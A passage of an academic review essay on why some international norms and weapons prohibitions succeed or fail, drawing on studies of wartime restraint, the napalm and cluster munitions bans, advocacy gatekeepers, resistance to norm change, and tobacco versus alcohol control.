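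Collier and Mahoney illustrate this distortion with hypothetical data on whether regional governments perform better where citizens are more engaged in civic life. Across all governments, each extra point of engagement is associated with 0.77 more points of performance, but with only 0.18 more among the best performers. A scholar who studied only the best performers would conclude that engagement hardly explains why some of them do better than others, which would be wrong even for those governments.

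Studies of successes are more reliable when they show how something happened. Geddes herself calls them "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about". If cabinet minutes show that ministers changed their minds after hearing from campaigners, that is evidence that the campaigners mattered in that case, whatever happened elsewhere. Political scientists call looking for such evidence process tracing.

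*Methods in Constructivist Approaches to International Security* (Checkel, 2017), a review of constructivist research on security, praises a 2008 book by Alastair Iain Johnston for doing this well. Johnston asked whether China's dealings with Asian regional organisations had changed how its officials saw their country's identity. He worked out what he should see if each of three mechanisms was at work, then compared more than 120 interviews with other sources, including private communications among Chinese officials.

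Most constructivists have been less explicit. Checkel surveyed nearly 100 articles from 1996 to 2016 and found that most named a method but made little effort to explain how they had applied it. He thinks the field has improved, and he allows for the limited space in journals. But focusing on a success in order to show how the norm worked is defensible only if the author actually traced the process.

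### Choosing and counting failures

Anyone who wants to add failures has to decide what counts as one. There is no norm against most things people do, usually because nobody has asked for one. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, propose that researchers include a negative case only if the outcome was possible. For instance, a scholar of social revolutions need not explain why the United States did not have one in 1900. By the same rule, a study of weapon bans should include a weapon that campaigners seriously tried to get banned, but can leave out one that nobody objected to.

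The principle is hard to apply to norms because some campaigns have only a slight chance of success. A scholar might count only campaigns that got governments to negotiate, or might count every petition. Suppose that 50 of the 80 failures in the invented example never got beyond a few pamphlets. If a scholar leaves them out as hopeless, the success rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, although no campaign has done better. Hindsight makes the choice harder because a campaign that lost can look as if it never had a chance.

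Scholars also have no agreed way to date the start or end of a campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink date the emergence of women's suffrage from 1848, but they also say that the international campaign began only in 1904 and was really three or four overlapping campaigns. Depending on the starting date, suffrage took either 82 or 26 years to reach the supposed tipping point in 1930. Someone listing campaigns in 1890 would probably have counted it as a failure.

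Failures also leave fewer records. A successful campaign often ends in a treaty with a date and a list of members, while a failed one may leave only a few private letters. King and colleagues compare this to the loss of early African sculpture, much of which was wooden and rotted away, leading some European scholars to underrate African art. They also cite the historian Charles Tilly's point that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, so scholars who explained how states form by comparing France, England and Spain were studying rare survivors.

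The surviving records of failed campaigns are probably misleading, because organisations are more likely than individuals to keep archives. The failures that scholars can find will therefore tend to be those that had an organisational platform. A scholar who compared these failures with successes might conclude that platforms make no difference, when the campaigns without platforms had failed and left no records.

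Gisselquist writes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists often complain that the textbook rules for choosing cases are impossibly difficult to follow. But a brief look at a few more cases can help. King and colleagues imagine a scholar who studies Poland and Czechoslovakia and concludes that mass opposition movements arise under lenient communist governments. A little reading about Hungary would raise doubts, because it had the most lenient communist government in Eastern Europe and no such movement.

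They also recommend choosing cases by the suspected cause instead of the outcome. A scholar of norms could pick some campaigns with skilled leaders and some without, and only then find out which succeeded. Where that is impractical, scholars can at least compare a few successes with failures from the same setting, as Legro did with limits on warfare.

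## What do comparisons of prohibitions that held and failed show?

In *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro (1997) listed the biases of norm research and compared three prohibitions that governments had promoted between the world wars: on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on bombing civilians and on chemical weapons. All three practices carried a stigma in 1939, and the Second World War then tested all three prohibitions. Britain and Germany never used gas against each other on the battlefield, but both eventually sank merchant ships without warning and bombed cities.

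### Three rules in one war

Scholars can easily argue in a circle by calling a norm strong because states obeyed it, then saying states obeyed it because it was strong. Legro avoided this by measuring each norm's robustness separately from wartime behaviour. He assessed its specificity (how clearly it defines what is forbidden), its durability (how long it has existed and how well it has survived violations) and its concordance (how widely governments accept it in their treaties and diplomacy).

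The submarine rule was the most robust. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. It extended much older rules for surface warships, and Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan had all accepted it. The rule on bombing was the weakest, because governments never agreed on a treaty defining lawful targets. The rule on chemical weapons fell in between. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 plainly banned their use in war, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

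Robustness does not seem to have decided what states did. The submarine rule was the most robust, but Germany had largely abandoned it within a year of the war's start, while the less robust rule on gas lasted in Europe until the end of the war. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. The captain had disobeyed Hitler's order to follow the rules, but Germany then relaxed those rules step by step.

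Legro's rival explanation was organisational culture, meaning each armed service's beliefs and habits about how to fight. These beliefs affect what a service buys, trains for and recommends, so when war starts, political leaders find some options ready and others barely prepared. He tested both explanations on eight cases, each covering one country's conduct with one kind of weapon, and gave half a mark where an explanation predicted a mixed result.

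| Explanation | What it looks at | Outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of the norm | How clear, lasting and widely accepted the rule was | 3.5 of 8 |
| Organisational culture | How each armed service preferred to fight | 7 of 8 |

Differences between Britain and Germany explain much of this gap. Both had accepted the same submarine rule, but the German submarine service had trained to attack shipping, while the British navy thought mainly in terms of battleships and kept to the rule for longer. In the air, Britain was the first to escalate. Its Bomber Command believed that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war, whereas the German air force had prepared mostly to support armies. Britain began regular attacks on German industrial areas in May 1940, some months before Germany began its sustained bombing of London. Neither army had much enthusiasm for gas, which depended on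 the wind and got in the way of its own troops.

American submarine warfare was the one case that neither explanation predicted. The United States had accepted the 1936 rule and had gone to war in 1917 largely over German submarine attacks. Its navy, like Britain's, was built around battleships, and its submarines had trained mainly to attack enemy warships. Both explanations therefore implied restraint, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The obvious reasons lie outside both explanations. Japan was an island empire that depended on imported oil and food, the American battle fleet was badly damaged, and other countries had already broken the rule.

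### How much weight can eight cases bear?

Culture's lead of 7 to 3.5 over robustness depends on how a few cases are judged. If another scholar reversed the outcomes of two cases that culture predicted correctly and robustness did not, robustness would lead by 5.5 to 5. German bombing is the most likely candidate. German aircraft devastated Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. Counting Germany as restrained in this period requires treating those raids as support for an advancing army, which is a defensible view but not the only one.

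Legro also judged the cultures himself, knowing how the war had gone. It is hard to describe what a navy believed in 1938 without being influenced by what it did in 1940. The half marks are a smaller problem, but a prediction of "mixed" is so vague that it gets some credit however a country behaves. The eight cases are also not independent, because Britain and Germany were at war and reacted to each other's actions.

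Including the American bombing of Japan, which is not among the eight cases, would probably have narrowed the gap between robustness and culture. The rule was weak and the United States broke it, as robustness predicts. Culture would have explained the case less well, because American airmen had committed themselves before the war to precise attacks on military and industrial targets, but then burned down much of Tokyo.

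Legro thought sceptics were wrong to dismiss norms, but that supporters had misjudged how norms matter and often exaggerated how much. German conduct at sea gives this view some support. Hitler's order to obey the submarine rule is hard to explain if the rule had no influence, even if the main worry was how neutral countries would react. But the order did not last, and a campaigner who judged the three prohibitions by their treaties in 1939 would have put the most trust in the submarine rule, which failed.

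### Rules made before the weapons were ready

Diplomats had tried to restrict the same three kinds of weapon 40 years earlier, before anyone had shown what the weapons could do in a major war. Russia invited governments to a peace conference at The Hague in 1899 and proposed limits on several new weapons. Acting that early seems sensible, because no armed service relies on the weapon yet and no industry depends on selling it.

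At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, Russia's proposal to ban submarines failed, partly because some governments thought submarines might be a cheap way to defend a coast. The conference did ban dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had opposed a permanent ban, arguing that aircraft might one day strike accurately enough to spare lives. When diplomats renewed the ban in 1907, several great powers, including Germany and France, refused to sign.

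The conference also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, objected that nobody had yet developed such a shell, and that gas was no crueller than drowning a ship's crew with a torpedo. Most of the other governments accepted the ban. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders in the ground, which kept to the wording of the ban but defeated its purpose. Both sides were soon firing gas shells.

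Governments in 1899 did not know what they would be giving up, which made some willing to promise and others unwilling to rule anything out. It also made the promises hard to word, because the diplomats who banned gas shells had not thought of cylinders. All these efforts looked like failures in 1918, but the ban on gas returned in stronger form in 1925 and largely held in Europe through the Second World War. The early attempt may have helped by marking gas out as a special kind of weapon. The early attempts to restrict submarines and bombing had no such later success in that war.

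### Precision bombing and the rule about civilians

Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *‘The most humane of all weapons’*, argue that the American air force committed itself to precision bombing for its own reasons, and that this commitment made sparing civilians the accepted moral standard for air war. Most accounts of bombing say instead that a growing belief that air forces should spare civilians pushed the United States towards precise weapons.

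They began by showing that people had not yet agreed on the standard. They coded 79 articles and editorials from the *New York Times* and international law journals, published between 1922 and 1935, for moral arguments about air power. From 1925 on, the arguments divided almost equally between two positions. Some speakers said that bombing had to spare civilians to be ethical. Others said that bombing civilians was the ethical choice because it would end wars quickly or deter countries from starting them.

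The second position, which seems shocking now, was respectable after the slaughter in the trenches. Billy Mitchell, who had commanded American air units in the First World War, argued that a country would collapse quickly once its civilians lost heart. A 1926 textbook at the air force's school said that targeting a whole population could achieve the military's aim at the least cost. In 1924 an opinion piece in the *New York Times* recommended gas attacks on cities.

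The moral case for sparing civilians had some self-interested supporters. The army and navy wanted to keep control of aircraft, and an independent air force needed its own mission, which strategic bombing would provide. At hearings in 1925, naval captain William Pye denounced attacks on civilian populations. He added that if Americans rejected strategic bombing on moral grounds, the main excuse for an independent air service would disappear.

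Better bombers and bombsights let the airmen claim that they would destroy an enemy's war effort from the air by hitting selected targets. This claim gave them an independent mission and answered their critics' moral objection. According to Goddard and Larkin, the airmen adopted their opponents' language, and open arguments for bombing civilians faded. Military officers had an advantage in this debate because they could claim to know which moral rules were practical.

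As the rule gained acceptance, its focus shifted from whether civilians died to whether the air force had followed a precise method. American officers still saw themselves as precision bombers during campaigns that killed enormous numbers of people. Goddard and Larkin estimate that American and British strategic bombing killed more than 600,000 people in Germany, and that a single night's raid on Tokyo killed more than 100,000. They argue that the doctrine of precision helped make this destruction possible because it let officers believe they were following the rule.

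This account persuasively explains how the argument within the United States changed, but it makes it hard to say what would count as breaking the norm. If a norm of sparing civilians is compatible with the bombing of Tokyo, a sceptic can reasonably say that the air force adopted only the language of the norm. Goddard and Larkin reply that military interest and moral belief cannot be separated so neatly, and that this language helped to establish the standard by which people still judge American air strikes. Other scholars give more credit to events after 1945, including public anger over the bombing of Korea and Vietnam and the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that protects civilians. Both explanations could be right, because a standard that airmen adopted for convenience in the 1930s could have gained real force later.

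Their account also complicates Legro's comparison, which treated the norm and the military's culture as competing explanations. In this case, the military's preferences helped decide which norm prevailed and what it meant. Someone who knew only that the norm had prevailed would probably give humanitarian campaigners too much credit.

### Why napalm and not cluster bombs?

A more recent comparison concerns whether governments agree to a prohibition in the first place. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) examines why they restricted napalm but not cluster munitions. Napalm is a sticky burning fuel, and cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 1978, governments began negotiating limits on both, along with other weapons considered especially cruel. The treaty they adopted in 1980, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, restricted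 napalm and other incendiary weapons but contained nothing on cluster munitions.

Napalm and cluster munitions are well suited to comparison. Both cause terrible injuries and can kill civilians indiscriminately, and the same institutions discussed both. Armed forces had not lost interest in either weapon. The United States used both on a large scale in Vietnam, and opponents of a napalm ban defended its military value in the talks. Cluster munitions are also a valid negative case by Mahoney and Goertz's rule, because governments seriously proposed banning them. In 1974, seven states proposed a ban on fragmentation weapons suited mainly to use against people, according to *History*, a page on the website of the later Convention on Cluster Munitions.

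Rosert's answer is salience, which she defines as the amount of attention an issue receives. She coded coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* from 1945 to October 1980, together with records from the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The newspapers gave napalm about seven times as much attention as cluster munitions. They reported 14 times as many protests and other mobilising events about napalm, and eight times as many statements blaming somebody for using, making or selling it.

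Napalm gained its lead during the Korean War. Daily reports from the front mentioned it in passing for about a year before anyone in the newspapers Rosert studied criticised its users, and for almost two years before organised protest began. Then a reporter described in detail a person burned by napalm, and readers who had seen the word every day were horrified to learn what it meant. Churches and civic groups condemned the weapon. Attention faded when the war ended, but the public already knew about napalm when American forces used it in Vietnam. Protesters made it a symbol of that war, and some burned military draft files with it.

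Cluster munitions never became a public issue of this kind. Rosert found no report that linked them to an anti-war demonstration. Attention peaked in 1978, when it emerged that Israel had used American-supplied cluster munitions against civilian targets in Lebanon, but there were few further events to keep the story going.

How people described the weapons also mattered. Critics called both napalm and cluster munitions deadly, destructive and indiscriminate. But everyone understood that napalm burned people, and the thought of burning to death frightened them. Descriptions of cluster munitions rarely explained what the weapon did to a body. Rosert treats attention and description as complementary, since even a vivid description has no effect if few people come across it.

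Attention in the press also carried over into diplomacy. Two secretaries-general of the United Nations, U Thant and Kurt Waldheim, singled out napalm or incendiary weapons in their reports and neglected cluster munitions. U Thant devoted a whole report to napalm in 1972. The Red Cross put both weapons on the agenda because it reviewed weapons systematically. Rosert calls the Red Cross a gatekeeper, a leading organisation whose decision to adopt an issue largely determines whether others take it up, but its support was not enough in the case of cluster munitions.

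The seven states, led by Sweden, at first pressed for bans on both napalm and cluster munitions. Their proposal on cluster munitions met resistance, and by 1976 the talks had moved towards weapons on which agreement looked more likely. Only Mexico was still pressing for a ban on cluster munitions when the final round of talks began, and no draft rule on them reached the main conference. Delegates felt that the public expected a result on napalm. The United States resisted until the last days, and the Soviet Union would agree only if the Americans did. According to one account that Rosert quotes, the persistence of the Swedish-led group and the memory of the Vietnam protests shamed the Americans into a concession.

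The rule they agreed on forbids incendiary attacks on civilians and on military targets among concentrations of civilians, but it does not ban the weapons. Rosert thinks the social norm against napalm is much stronger than the legal one.

Rosert's evidence that attention came before protest is weaker than it looks. She counts any mention of a weapon as attention, and people can hardly protest against a weapon that nobody has mentioned, so some of this ordering was inevitable. The comparison also cannot fully separate attention from the horror of fire, which may have produced both the coverage and the ban. Two newspapers, one American and one British, are a small sample of world opinion. Rosert acknowledges that influence runs in both directions and that attention alone does not explain every norm. She does show that a cruel weapon, an accepted legal principle and a respected gatekeeper were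 not enough to produce a ban, although someone who had studied only napalm could have concluded that they were.

### What had changed by 2008?

Governments adopted a full ban on cluster munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Rosert's newspaper data end in 1980, so they cannot explain the ban, but several other changes probably helped bring it about.

People later knew more about the harm cluster munitions cause. *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a history by the Monitor, the research arm of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, points out that supporters of a ban in the 1970s did not know that unexploded bomblets would still be killing people in Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia more than four decades later. NATO's use of cluster bombs in Yugoslavia in 1999 revived concern.

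Campaigners could also build on the landmine treaty of 1997 by arguing that an unexploded bomblet is in effect a landmine. Defenders of cluster munitions answered that newer models rarely failed to explode. Nonproliferation eLearning's *cluster munitions*, a teaching text, describes how a 2007 report undermined this defence. The report found that bomblets Israel had used in Lebanon failed close to 10 percent of the time, compared with a claimed rate of 1 to 2 percent. By then the burden of proof had also shifted from supporters of a ban to governments that wanted to keep some types, which had to show that those types were harmless to civilians.

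Norway had meanwhile taken the issue of cluster munitions out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the consensus rule allowed the United States and Russia to keep blocking a ban. It invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of the 49 that came supported a ban. By the end of 2008, 95 states had signed the resulting treaty. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, describes quick cascades of support for both this treaty and the landmine treaty, although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. The new forum made agreement easier but left out some of the countries whose conduct mattered most.

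The older norms may also have helped delay the ban on cluster munitions. HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a summary of Rosert's doctoral project at a German peace research institute, sets out the idea that a norm against one weapon can make others seem acceptable. On this view, the rules on napalm and landmines drew attention away from cluster munitions or made them look legitimate by comparison. The landmine ban could have first delayed a ban on cluster munitions and later given campaigners a model for one. If so, counting each prohibition as a separate success or failure leaves out its effects on efforts to ban other weapons.

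### Which prohibitions hold?

Governments' agreement to a rule is a poor guide to whether they will obey it in a war. The submarine rule had a precise text and the signatures of every major naval power, which is more than most campaigns achieve, but there was no way to make a navy give up a method that looked likely to win. Rosert's evidence suggests that public attention can get a reluctant great power to sign, though signing does not guarantee that its armed forces will comply later.

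The ban on gas is the clearest success among the older prohibitions, but it did not always hold. Italy used gas against Ethiopians and Japan used it against the Chinese, neither of whom could retaliate with gas. Britain and Germany both could, and they did not use it against each other in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation therefore explains much of the restraint, along with the armies' dislike of the weapon. Stigma may also have contributed. When British leaders planned to use gas on their own beaches if Germany invaded in 1940, some officers objected that this would throw away the country's moral advantage.

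Stigma may also have worked earlier and less visibly, because officers are less likely to build a career on a weapon that the public finds disgusting and that politicians may never let them use. If so, part of what Legro credited to military culture was an effect of the norm, and his comparison understates what the campaign against gas achieved. This argument fits submarines poorly, because navies kept building them and training with them despite the rule. Stigma therefore seems much more likely to work before an organisation comes to depend on a practice than after it has made that practice part of its plans.

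Governments discussed every one of these weapons at an international conference, so even the failures here had gone further than many proposals ever do.

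## Why do campaigns for new norms fail?

Many proposed norms fail before any government discusses them because the organisations that could campaign for them never take them up. Such failures leave few records, so Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, picked a serious harm that human rights groups had largely ignored and asked people who worked in the field about it.

### An issue that nobody took up

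*Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (Carpenter 2007) treats the stigma against children born of wartime rape as an issue that advocates did not adopt. Families may reject or abandon these children, neighbours may call them children of the enemy, and some states deny them citizenship. If norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people appeal to most cultures, as Keck and Sikkink thought, this should have been one of the easiest causes to promote.

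Carpenter's article draws on focus groups with humanitarian workers. Her report for practitioners, *Protecting children born of sexual violence and exploitation in conflict zones*, describes four such groups that her team held in New York, Geneva and Pittsburgh between December 2004 and March 2005. The 29 participants came mostly from large organisations such as UNICEF, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The researchers tried to mix specialists in child protection with specialists in violence against women. They first asked generally what women and children need during and after wars, and only later asked about children born of rape. Two members of the team separately coded the transcripts, marking where participants disagreed and where they linked these children to issues already on the humanitarian agenda.

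Nobody mentioned the children when answering the opening questions. Once the researchers raised the subject, many participants called it important and neglected, and 65 percent said such children were at particular risk of stigma or exclusion. Their initial failure to mention the children is better evidence than what they said when prompted, because few aid workers would tell a researcher that a group of vulnerable children did not matter.

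Participants also gave reasons for caution. They could not agree on which children the category should include or what to call them. Some recalled that the label "AIDS orphans", which was meant to attract donors, had sometimes increased stigma. Others assumed that existing programmes for rape survivors or young children already reached these children, but no one was monitoring whether they did.

Carpenter's short blog post *Where is the Global Attention to Children Born of War?* offers a simpler explanation, that no one takes responsibility for the issue. Child protection agencies see it as a matter of violence against women and leave it to women's groups, which focus on the women and leave the children to the child protection agencies. Her 2007 article similarly concludes that whether advocates adopt an issue depends mainly on relations between issue networks, and less on what happens within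 any one of them.

The explanation fits this case well, but Carpenter chose the case because the issue had been neglected, so one cannot tell from it how often issues that fall between fields are neglected. The landmine campaign also crossed several fields, since its six founding organisations included a mine-clearance charity, a veterans' group, medical charities and Human Rights Watch. Falling between fields may prevent a campaign only when no organisation sees a reason to take up the issue first.

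Some of the caution was also reasonable, because publicity could have exposed individual children to more abuse. *Protecting children* recommends raising general awareness of the issue while taking care that aid programmes do not single out particular children. Similarly, *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise* points out that presenting a domestic conflict to the world as a human rights issue can hurt a group's chances at home.

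### How gatekeepers choose

Carpenter and several colleagues next asked how the leading organisations choose among the issues people bring to them. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), they held focus groups with people working on human security, a field concerned with the safety of individuals more than that of states. Participants mentioned the issue, the person proposing it, the organisation considering it, the political context and relations within the advocacy network. But when they judged specific proposals, they talked most consistently about the issue itself and relations within the network. Carpenter and her colleagues argue that these relations also affect how the organisations see an issue and the people promoting it.

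Her book *"Lost" Causes*, from the same year, follows one campaign to get help for civilians harmed in war, one against autonomous weapons, and one to persuade human rights organisations to condemn the circumcision of infant boys. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Carpenter finds that gatekeepers prefer issues with an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a credible solution and some emotional appeal. They also want a new issue to differ from the ones they already work on without clashing with them.

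The campaign against infant circumcision failed most of these tests. Amnesty International had no medical proof that the procedure was harmful, and the people to blame would have been the boys' own parents. The World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme were promoting male circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV. The issue also competed with female genital mutilation, which most human rights advocates considered much graver. Campaigners no longer called that practice circumcision, which may also have made it harder to present the circumcision of boys as a similar wrong.

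Carpenter argues that an issue's merits do not determine whether it becomes a norm. The circumcision case is weak evidence for this, because a human rights organisation had a good reason to refuse a campaign against a practice that doctors were recommending. The case of children born of wartime rape is better evidence, because practitioners agreed that the need was real.

Clifford Bob had studied the same process from the petitioners' side in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005). He argued that local movements compete for the support of a few foreign organisations that control most of the money, staff and political access, and that the neediest movements often lose. One of his main cases is the Ogoni, a small people in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta. Their leaders, including the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, got little help abroad when they stressed political autonomy and minority rights, but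 much more when they stressed the pollution caused by the oil company Shell. Neighbouring peoples with similar grievances attracted far less attention. Bob also compared Mexico's Zapatista rebels, who became world-famous, with another Mexican rebel group that did not.

These comparisons are good evidence that skilled entrepreneurs matter, because Bob studied movements that failed to find foreign backers as well as those that found them. But foreign backing did not guarantee victory. Nigeria's military government hanged Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists in 1995, at the height of their international fame.

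### Can campaigners get round the gatekeepers?

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Laura Breen think Bob and Carpenter overstate the gatekeepers' control. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (2019), which they published in a later form in 2024, follows six disarmament campaigns from 1992 onwards. They mapped the links between organisations' websites, interviewed campaigners and traced people's careers. The same few people kept turning up in leading positions, often after changing employers.

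Campaigners could sometimes start a campaign without the gatekeepers. Richard Moyes, a veteran of the campaign against cluster munitions, wanted to restrict the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities but could not interest his own organisation. In 2011 he left to found Article 36 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the cluster munitions campaign. They used their contacts to build a coalition, which attracted organisations that had shown little interest in the issue. The Red Cross was slow to support even the landmine campaign. It first favoured technical rules, such as requiring mines to destroy themselves, and endorsed a ban only in February 1994, about 16 months after the campaign began.

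A campaign can miss its best moment because the people who could run it are working on something else. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that the timing of campaigns depended less on public events than on when experienced staff were free. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch tried to draw attention to small arms after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but other organisations were busy with landmines. A network on small arms formed only in October 1998, after governments had agreed to the landmine treaty.

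Competition between organisations can also produce bad campaigns. Organisations that join early have more say over how a campaign describes an issue and what it demands, so they have a reason to start before they are ready. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, some launch campaigns without enough money, staff or political support, and these campaigns draw attention away from other causes.

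One of their arguments against gatekeeping is weaker than it looks, because only two of its four examples fit. They note that Carpenter found disarmament organisations paying no attention to four weapons issues in 2009, and say that campaigns on all four began within a few years. That is true of explosive weapons and autonomous weapons, but governments had already banned blinding lasers in 1995, and a coalition against uranium weapons had existed since 2003.

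The study's choice of cases is a bigger problem. All six campaigns got started, so none could involve an issue that gatekeepers had successfully blocked. Human Rights Watch, which Carpenter considers one of the two main gatekeepers on disarmament, also helped found the landmine campaign. The study shows that gatekeepers sometimes follow others, but it can't show how often their refusal ends a campaign.

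The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. Moyes and Nash could bypass reluctant organisations because they already knew everyone in the field. Opponents of infant circumcision had no such contacts among human rights organisations. In both accounts, a small group of people largely decides which proposals are seriously considered, and an outsider with a good cause may never reach them.

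### The advantages of defending the status quo

A campaign that gets a hearing usually faces people who want to keep the existing rules. Alan Bloomfield calls them norm antipreneurs, and argues in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015) that defenders of an entrenched rule have built-in advantages over its challengers. Bloomfield thinks scholars neglected these defenders because most of the cases they studied were ones in which norms had changed.

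Campaigners have to persuade others that the present rule causes a serious problem and that their new rule would solve it. Their opponents need to defeat only one of these arguments. They can say the problem is exaggerated, or they can accept that it is serious and criticize the solution, which is usually untested. Bloomfield cites later work by Legro, who found that people tend to keep an old idea unless it fails badly and a credible alternative already has some support.

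Attempts to set global labour standards failed largely because of arguments of this kind. Labour and human rights activists presented the standards as protection for vulnerable workers in poor countries. Opponents, mostly from those countries, replied that rich countries were imposing their will on poor ones and protecting their own industries from competition. Both replies drew on principles at least as well established as the activists' own.

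International institutions add to the defenders' advantage because they usually make change harder than inaction. A treaty conference that works by consensus gives every participant a veto, and each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has one. States can also refuse to let the International Court of Justice hear a case, which prevents a ruling that might strengthen a new norm.

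Opponents can also weaken a norm by delaying its use. Bloomfield's main example is the responsibility to protect, the principle that other countries should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Governments endorsed it at a United Nations summit in 2005. Two years later, a mission sent by the Human Rights Council criticized abuses in the Sudanese region of Darfur in language close to that of the principle. Sudan rallied Arab and Asian governments to block discussion of the mission's report, and the council turned to another group, whose report did not mention the principle. Meanwhile, China argued that the Security Council should not invoke the principle while the General Assembly was still discussing it. Opponents in the General Assembly's budget committee held up money for the Secretary-General's work on the principle until 2010.

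Opponents made these moves without having to argue that governments may massacre their citizens. This makes the opponents hard for campaigners to shame, because a request for more discussion sounds responsible. Delay also deprives a new norm of the precedents it needs.

Voting rules that obstruct a campaign can protect its gains if it later wins. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits, which at first protected the whaling countries. Opponents of whaling recruited new members to reach that majority, and membership rose from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. The whaling countries then needed three quarters of the votes to reverse the decision. By the time Bloomfield wrote, the commission had 89 members, split about equally. The whaling side needed about 89 new allies, not the roughly 45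 he estimated, which would have given it only two thirds of the votes. In 2019 Japan instead left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Bloomfield's argument better explains why new norms struggle in general than why a particular one fails, because every campaign, including the successful ones, faces some existing rule or practice. Determined opponents also lose in some of his examples. The whaling countries lost in 1982, and the Secretary-General eventually got his money. To test the argument, scholars would need to compare many proposals and check whether those that faced vetoes or consensus rules failed more often. Bloomfield does not attempt this, and he claims only that defenders often have an advantage.

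Bob's 2012 book on conservative networks found that rivals used much the same tactics against each other. Bloomfield replies that this may be true where international rules are weak, as with gun control, but that rivals cannot use the same tactics when one of them already has a treaty or a veto on its side. If he is right, copying a successful campaign's methods will not help much in an institution with stricter voting rules.

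### Why tobacco and not alcohol?

Some proposals fail mainly because they fit badly with what people already accept. Amitav Acharya compared two proposals for Southeast Asia in the 1990s. The region's governments adapted cooperative security, partly because they wanted to keep their central role in new regional forums. They largely rejected a proposal to put more pressure on one another over human rights, because it clashed with their long-standing rule against interfering in each other's affairs. The same governments considered both ideas in the same decade, so a general hostility to foreign norms cannot explain the difference.

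Fit is harder to judge for tobacco and alcohol. Both are legal, addictive and harmful, and large companies profit from both. Yet governments adopted a binding treaty on tobacco control in 2003 and only a voluntary strategy on alcohol in 2010. *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas?* (Gneiting 2016) discusses this contrast as part of a project that compared three pairs of health issues. The issues in each pair caused similar harm but received different amounts of attention.

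One explanation is that tobacco's harm is clearer than alcohol's because, according to Gneiting, the causal chain from use to disease is more direct. Clear evidence may have been necessary, but it was plainly not enough, since scientists had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer and the tobacco treaty came half a century later. Alcohol was also once more disreputable than tobacco. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while cigarettes were becoming more popular.

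Another explanation is that no amount of smoking is healthy, whereas many people long believed that moderate drinking was harmless or even good for them. Tobacco campaigners can therefore condemn the product itself, while alcohol campaigners have usually had to condemn excess. Scientific opinion has since moved closer to the campaigners' view, and in 2023 the World Health Organization's European office stated that no level of alcohol consumption is safe. No treaty has followed, but tobacco control took decades, so it is too early to test this explanation fairly.

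Industry opposition alone cannot explain the difference, because tobacco companies were rich and fought hard. But they had lost much of their credibility by the time governments negotiated the treaty. American lawsuits in the 1990s had released internal documents showing that the companies had hidden what they knew about the dangers of smoking. Gneiting says the alcohol industry learned from this and built a reputation for social responsibility. An industry's reputation is partly a result of earlier campaigning, so it is hard to treat as a separate cause.

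Gneiting also credits the tobacco control network, which agreed to present smoking as a matter of public health rather than individual responsibility. It won over other parts of government with economic arguments and kept the tobacco industry out. Bringing in new allies usually makes it harder to agree on a message, but tobacco campaigners may have found agreement easier because tobacco has no safe level of use. If so, the network's unity came partly from the issue itself, and alcohol campaigners could not have matched it just by organising better.

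The comparison cannot separate these explanations. The project identified ten factors, including leadership, funding, allies, opponents and the severity of the problem, but had only three pairs of issues, and tobacco and alcohol differ on several factors at once. The comparison does count against Finnemore and Sikkink's suggestion that temperance failed because a norm against drinking lacked the appeal of norms protecting the vulnerable. Adults also choose to smoke, yet governments agreed to a treaty on tobacco.

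Gneiting argues, sensibly, that successful advocates both pick easy issues and make their issues easier. They can change whom the public blames for the deaths a product causes, though not how many people it kills. Bob's work suggests that skill strongly affects whether a cause gets a hearing. Whether the cause then becomes a rule depends more on things campaigners can change only slowly, such as voting procedures, the strength of opponents and what people already believe.

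### Failures that come before successes

A failed campaign may still help a later one. Gneiting notes that a global treaty on tobacco seemed highly unrealistic only a few years before governments adopted it, and concludes that pursuing the seemingly impossible can be the most rational strategy in the long run. The example shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible, but the conclusion is also subject to success bias because it relies on a campaign that succeeded.

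If Legro is right that an old rule stays in place after it fails unless a credible replacement is ready, a losing campaign could help by keeping an unpopular idea available until a crisis comes. The proposal to ban cluster munitions, which governments dropped in the 1970s and accepted in 2008, may be an example. However, the later campaigners relied more on methods and contacts from the successful landmine campaign than on the earlier proposal.

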